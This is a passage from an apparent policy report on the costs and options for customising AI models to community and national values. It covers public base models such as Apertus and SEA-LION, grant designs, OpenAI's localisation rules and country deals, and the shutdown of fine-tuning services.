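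The researchers tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and checking whether its scores fell. This shows the judge can recognize a damaged answer, but a better test for values would compare its choices with those of Swiss residents. Only 226 of the roughly four million examples used in supervised fine-tuning were about the charter, though this stage set most of a model's stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

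*Apertus* does not mention buying human comparisons. Buying one for each controversial prompt would have cost about $103,000 at the low price given earlier, roughly a tenth of the electricity bill, though Swiss wages would raise the figure. The team may now get some feedback for free. ICTjournal's *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026) reports that people who use Apertus 1.5 in Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, can choose to send feedback to the researchers. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the project, said open models had lacked this kind of feedback. But people who choose a privacy-focused assistant and then volunteer feedback may not be typical of the Swiss public.

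### Who gains from a public base model

A public base model mainly helps organizations that have engineers. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists a translation service for the canton of Ticino, tools for journalists at the Basel news site Bajour, and a framework for medical models. These users wanted to know what they were building on, or to keep sensitive documents in-house, and none of them needed a model with different values.

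Apertus's license lets anyone adapt it, including for commercial use, but running the model still costs money. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) says the organization set aside more than 115,000 processor-hours to offer the model to the public. At $4 an hour, that is worth about $460,000. A congregation would also have to pay for its own data, engineer and tests, as it would with Qwen3-8B, another model that is free to download.

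The benefit of a public model therefore depends on how it compares with the free models that companies release. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Schlag says competing with the leading private models isn't the aim. For most small groups, good answers probably matter more than openness about the training data, although a group that distrusts companies may disagree.

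Singapore's spending has helped people in a poorer neighboring country. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* describes a S$70 million program (about US$54 million at S$1.30 to the dollar) that develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. The Indonesian technology company GoTo has used the program's models in its applications. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), gave this example when a member of parliament asked what the program had achieved and how the government measured it. The ministry also cited the skills that local engineers had gained, but gave no performance figures.

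SEA-LION's developers publish its models and datasets, so other countries can build on them. According to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, the developers expect users to fine-tune SEA-LION for their own purposes. Indonesia can save on language training this way, but Singapore still decides which languages come first. A version from October 2025 builds on Alibaba's Qwen and may have inherited some of its leanings.

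In the largest of these awards, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, to develop open models that help scientists. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that public money achieves more when developers publish their experiments, because in some cases 82% of a training effort is exploratory work. At that rate, a $1 million project would spend $180,000 on the final model and $820,000 on exploratory work, and a company would normally keep the lessons from that work to itself.

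Other projects have already used work that Ai2 published. Apertus took most of its preference-training prompts from an Ai2 collection, and Banerjee and colleagues used an Ai2 model to compare human and AI feedback. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, which researchers can study on modest hardware. They would be a poor choice for a bereavement charity because they are base models.

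Even Ai2 may struggle to keep up with companies. When its chief executive left in 2026, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the cost of research on the largest open models was "extraordinary". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. A nonprofit could much more easily contribute preference data, which companies undersupply.

The European Union is also funding base models, including €20.6 million for OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project to build open models for European languages. Apertus reused 157,000 synthetic examples from EuroBlocks, a dataset made for the earlier EU-backed model EuroLLM, so EU spending has already helped a country outside the EU.

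Current AI, an international partnership founded in 2025, wants to support a range of public alternatives. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* says the partnership is mobilizing $2.5 billion over five years, though that figure is a target. Its first chatbot is still experimental, but the developers built it in seven weeks because they could start from Apertus and other open software. They designed it not to present itself as a person or try to keep users talking. A community could use the same approach to build a chatbot that reflects its own values without training a model.

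These programs describe their spending mainly in terms of models, computing and language, so preference data probably receive a very small share of it.

### Free computing for researchers

A funder can give away computing time on the condition that projects publish their results, as EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* does. The initiative began in December 2023 with more than 10 million processor-hours, worth about $40 million at $4 an hour, and planned to distribute another 10–20 million in 2026. Large grants are for requests of more than 500,000 hours, worth $2 million at the same rate, and require a key team member from the group of institutions that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL. Smaller grants are open to teams with a member from any Swiss academic institution.

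Researchers gain most from free processors. A congregation would save little, because processors are one of its smallest expenses. A country building a model for a neglected language would save far more, but both would still have to pay annotators and engineers.

### Grants that let communities choose

A community with a cash grant can decide for itself whether it needs an engineer, a dataset or only a better prompt. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations in the United States, an average of about $195,000. The small fine-tune budgeted earlier would cost a community with willing volunteers about $18,000, less than a tenth of the average grant. The organizations can also spend the money on rent or counselors, and many probably have better uses for it than a custom model.

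Some funders pay for public discussion of AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $3 million for AI Civics, a project on how communities can influence AI. The project will start with meetings in public libraries, which could help a community decide what it wants from a model. Turning its conclusions into training data would take more money and different skills.

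Language projects get more direct support. LINGUA Africa, funded by the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, or about one in 30. The projects cover more than 50 African languages. The grants can pay for creating datasets, but the program's purpose is to strengthen languages, and a developer won't learn from a dataset of Hausa speech how Hausa speakers want a model to talk about marriage.

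Competition on this scale also takes time from the groups that lose. If each of the 774 unsuccessful applicants spent 20 hours on its proposal, they spent about 15,500 hours in total. A short first application would waste less of their time.

### What $1 million buys

The table uses the earlier prices and assumes that running a grant program takes 10% of the money.

| Purchase | Amount | Possible use | Costs that remain |
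|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with three annotators each | 237,000 | 5,000 comparisons for each of 47 communities | Preparation, training, hosting and staff |
| Computing time at $4 an hour | 250,000 hours | 28 H100 processors running all year | Data and staff |
| Grants of $20,000 | 45 | A small fine-tune for each of 45 communities with volunteers | About $413,000 in the second year |

The table omits a public base model because $1 million wouldn't have paid for the electricity for Apertus, although it would have covered Latam-GPT's reported funding.

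The comparisons are the only purchase in the table that people outside the program could copy in full. They would form a dataset about the size of Community Alignment, and a funder could choose to cover languages and religions that companies have neglected. But the dataset would have no effect unless someone had the staff to train a model on it. A funder should prefer this option if it has found groups ready to use the data, particularly if those groups agree on enough to share judgements.

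The computing would reach the most people if it ran adapted models that communities already have. By the earlier estimate, 28 processors running a small model could serve communities with about 560,000 members. Few communities have such models yet, so most of that capacity would probably go unused.

The grants cover everything a community needs in the first year, but they help the fewest communities and are the most exposed to low demand. The program would cost $22 per user if 1,000 people in each community used its model, but $444 if only 50 did. A nonprofit that pays its staff could afford a constitution with $20,000, but not a fine-tune.

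The same money would reach more congregations if they pooled their resources. Three groups of 20 congregations, with each group sharing an engineer and a common dataset as in the earlier example, would cost about $802,000 before hosting and changes of base model. The funder would reach 60 congregations instead of 45 and have almost $200,000 left for those later costs. It could also publish the three common datasets for congregations outside the program to use.

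If the funder doesn't yet know which communities want a model, it could make the grants in two stages. It could first spend $100,000 on 100 grants of $1,000, each of which would pay for the 20 hours of staff time described earlier to write a prompt and try it out. After a month, the 40 groups whose members used their prompts most could apply for $20,000 each. With $100,000 for administration, this would also cost $1 million, and the other 60 groups would keep their prompts.

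## What customization do AI labs offer, and on what terms?

Labs can customize a model more cheaply than anyone else, but so far they have mostly changed its language, tone and style of teaching. A group that wants deeper changes has fewer options than a year ago, because OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models. In every case the lab sets the limits and can change its terms.

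### Why customization costs a lab so little

A lab has already paid to train its model and build its app. To add a setting for a new group, it only has to write and test some instructions, then process a slightly longer prompt whenever someone uses the setting. OpenAI (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI spent $1 million on a setting that made ChatGPT console people from within their faith, and one in 1,000 of those users chose it, development would cost about $1.11 per user. By comparison, the congregation of 4,000 in the earlier example had to raise $15 per member for its own model.

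The running cost is also small. At the price given earlier for Inkling 2 Small, adding 1,000 tokens of instructions to each message would cost $0.15 a year for someone who sends 500 messages a year. And the setting would be in an app that people already use, an advantage the groups in the Community Models trial never had.

But the same $1 million would come to $250 per user if there were only 4,000 users. A lab therefore has little reason to build a setting for one small church, so its members have to write their own instructions. Labs have more reason to work with whole countries.

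### What OpenAI will change for a country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) sets out the company's localization policy. OpenAI wants its models to speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", but it limits how much any country can customize the models.

Some limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every use of its models. The company won't allow the models to enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also forbids using them to exclude or manipulate people, undermine their autonomy or weaken their participation in civic life, and it promises to protect privacy.

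OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to reliable safety information. A local version can use a different language or tone, but OpenAI won't let it alter the facts or present them less evenly. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT has to state in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It also has to point out anything added.

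Suppose a country bans criticism of its state religion, and a user there asks how other faiths explain death. Under the policy, ChatGPT could leave out the banned criticism if it told the user it was doing so, but it couldn't quietly present the official doctrine as the only one.

The rule about facts is less clear when a user wants advice. In the grief example, giving a local bereavement service's number is clearly acceptable. Suggesting prayer to everyone in a devout country would change more than the tone, but it wouldn't change any facts. It is unclear from the policy whether a government could ask for that.

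OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that users and developers can override with an explicit instruction, so a Catholic user can ask for Catholic advice and a Catholic charity can build an app that gives it. But OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which rules out slanting the facts for every citizen at a Catholic government's request.

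These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company says its current models don't fully follow them, partly because training can lag behind the rules or have unintended effects. It has published tests for its rules, and outsiders could run similar tests on localized versions.

### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI's main example of localization is an app for Estonian schools that runs on ChatGPT Edu. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay about the Greek gods if a student asks for one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

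Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as helping a student plan and asking them to explain their reasoning. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. The app answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how the team refines the system instructions in response to users' feedback. The program's leaders also want the app to give a student in trouble Estonia's emergency number, 112, instead of America's 911.

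The app changes what the model treats as a helpful answer, which for a teacher is a question of values. But most parents probably agree that homework should make students think, so the pilot doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a government asked for different answers about religion or marriage.

The pilot year has a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. That is about €200 for each of the roughly 20,000 students in the program, although it also covers teacher training and research. By March 2026, about two months after the national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. A randomized trial is measuring whether the app helps students learn.

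Estonia also got OpenAI and Google to agree not to train their models on students' data and to store the data only in approved data centers, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Estonian law treats a student's chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. With 20,000 students in the program, Estonia is a tiny market for OpenAI, which probably cares more about having an example to show other governments.

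### OpenAI for Countries

The Estonian work is part of OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments that OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025. OpenAI offered to help build data centers in partner countries, provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT, and raise money with them for local startups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. OpenAI coordinates the program with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* notes that US export controls give the government some control over where the technology can go.

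The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The UAE will match every dollar it spends on the cluster and the surrounding data center project with a dollar invested in American AI infrastructure. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) said the total could reach $20 billion. Few of the poorer states discussed earlier could afford such terms.

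The UAE is the clearest reported case of a government seeking a chatbot with its own political outlook. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI is working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government. It would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI is adapting an existing model because retraining one would cost too much.

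The public would still get the global version of ChatGPT, with notices where local law restricts an answer. But OpenAI's promises about facts and disclosure cover products it offers directly to consumers, so they might not apply to a version for officials. In that case, only the red lines would apply.

Other agreements mainly provide access. In May 2026 Malta became the first country to offer ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, to all its citizens. Anyone who completes a course on AI gets a year's subscription for free (OpenAI, 2026). Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the retail value at about $130 million if every resident took part. By early November only about 32,000 people had finished the course, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Their subscriptions would cost $7.7 million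 at retail.

Malta's actual price is secret because the government refused to publish the contract, citing commercial confidentiality, though it offered to let an opposition member of parliament read it in private. Even the $7.7 million is almost 13 times the earlier illustrative budget for adapting a model for a country of 10 million, but the two amounts buy different things. Malta's subscribers get a much stronger model, with no announced change in its values.

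Kazakhstan's agreement provides at least 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licenses a year for three years, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*. The Times of Central Asia reports that private funders cover the whole cost. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* puts the normal license fee for US government bodies, now waived, at $15 per user per month. At that rate, 165,000 licenses would cost $29.7 million a year, though OpenAI may charge less for education.

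Chile, which coordinates Latam-GPT, signed a much looser agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that it is non-binding and commits neither side to invest or buy anything. It covers training for civil servants, AI for the science ministry's paperwork and help for startups. Chile can therefore continue its regional model while trying OpenAI's products, but so far the agreement gives it no influence over how ChatGPT answers Chileans.

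### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Until 2026, any organization could upload training data to OpenAI and get a private, fine-tuned version of one of its models without negotiating a contract. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable for closing this service.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones |
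| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and some other older models |
| January 6, 2027 | No customer can train a new model |
| When a base model retires | Every custom model built on it stops working |

Suppose a bereavement charity had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano in 2025. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut the model down in October, and recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. But Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that the company won't add new models to the fine-tuning service while phasing it out. So the charity would probably have to turn its examples into a prompt or use them to train an open-weight model elsewhere. It couldn't keep running its old model, because OpenAI never let customers download the weights.

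A prompt is much easier to move. OpenAI also planned to withdraw its tool for storing reusable prompts on November 30, but customers only had to copy the text into their own software.

OpenAI explained in an email to developers that newer models follow instructions so well that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. That is plausible for most business uses, such as making a model write in a set format, but less certain for values. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, putting sample answers in a prompt did little to move models towards traditional or survival values, while training worked much better. Those tests used older Llama models, so a devout community should try prompting a current model before paying for training.

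Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize, who thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. A congregation belongs to the second group, and OpenAI has little reason to keep a service running for the few small groups that want to change a model's values.

### Fine-tuning from other companies

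According to Sawers, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock in May 2026. Both are managed services, so the customer supplies the data and the provider trains and hosts the model. This saves the customer engineering time but leaves it dependent on the provider to keep the model running, as OpenAI's customers were.

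Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, gives customers more time. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting custom versions until March 31, 2027. New customers had to start by March 31, 2026. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Microsoft allows training until the base model retires, then keeps custom versions running for another year. Groups still have to find a replacement, but the extra year gives them time to test it.

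Mistral, the French company whose model Sarvam adapted, offers another option because some of its models are open-weight. That was less useful to Estonia, which wanted a finished product for schools. Estonian officials opened talks with Mistral but found that its product wasn't ready.

A group can compare a quote for managed fine-tuning with the $540 cited earlier for five training runs on Inkling 2 Small through Tinker, but the hosting price and the retirement date matter more.

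### Asking the public about the defaults

A lab can also change its standard model to suit more people, which would leave fewer groups needing their own version. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, meant to improve the Model Spec, the rules for OpenAI's main products. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI instead produced a separate experimental model.

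Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Every prompt came with four answers, three of them written to reflect different opinions. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

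The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. The rules are vague enough to support different rankings, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read them. The model could therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like. Zhang and colleagues found that models matched only 41% of people's preferences, but they looked at the answers models write, so the two results don't contradict each other.

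OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher realized that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. They were less willing to change rules near the top of the hierarchy. They also considered dangers that participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass manipulation under a more permissive rule. That concern is reasonable, but the public's role was only advisory. OpenAI didn't check with participants that the new wording reflected what they meant.

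A survey like this is cheap for a lab. If each participant judged 12 prompts at ten minutes each, paying them $15 an hour would cost about $30,000, far less than a cent for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. But it is a poor substitute for customization. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 for each of the other countries, and every participant could read English. Even a perfectly representative sample would produce only one set of defaults, and people who disagreed with them would still have to change the settings themselves.

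OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different outlook. These would come much closer to what communities want, at little cost to them. The company has published the survey data, so a group could reuse the prompts to test its own model.

### Protection and dependence

Fixed limits on customization can protect people from their own government or from a majority. Suppose 80% of a country's citizens want its chatbot to tell the other 20% that their religion is false. A government with its own model can make it say this, and the minority may never find out what the model leaves out. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT has to disclose omissions required by law and preserve the balance of facts. Users abroad can also ask the same question and compare the answers.

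This protection depends on OpenAI's willingness to disappoint important customers. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and that OpenAI's chief executive may seek more money from the Emirates. A customer that is also an investor is harder to refuse. Albergotti thinks bad publicity is the immediate risk for a lab that censors. That risk gives a lab some reason to refuse censorship requests, but only if outsiders can see what it has agreed to. Malta's secret contract therefore sets a bad precedent, even though it seems to involve no censorship.

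If ChatGPT becomes too restrictive, people can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where neither OpenAI nor a government can block its answers. This helps people with technical skills and good hardware most.

The limits also leave the final decision with OpenAI, whose leaders most users can't vote out. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can comment, and OpenAI has often made changes in response. But a community that objects to a rule has no right of appeal, and a foreign government also has to consider what the US government will allow.

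Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compares Malta's free year to the credits that cloud companies give new customers, who then find it hard to leave. After a year, when many citizens will be used to ChatGPT, Malta will have to pay again, ask them to pay, or let them return to the free version.

Estonia has protected itself better by giving teachers both ChatGPT and Gemini and remaining open to a European supplier. It can also apply its 19 criteria to any company's model. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) describes plans to reach another 38,000 students in 2026, so the cost of switching will rise, but Estonia will be able to use the criteria to check whether a replacement teaches as well.

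A small group can similarly keep its prompt, its members' judgements and its test messages in its own files, and run the 200-prompt values test on an open-weight model once a year for about $840. If its lab changes the terms, the group will already know how well the open-weight model works.
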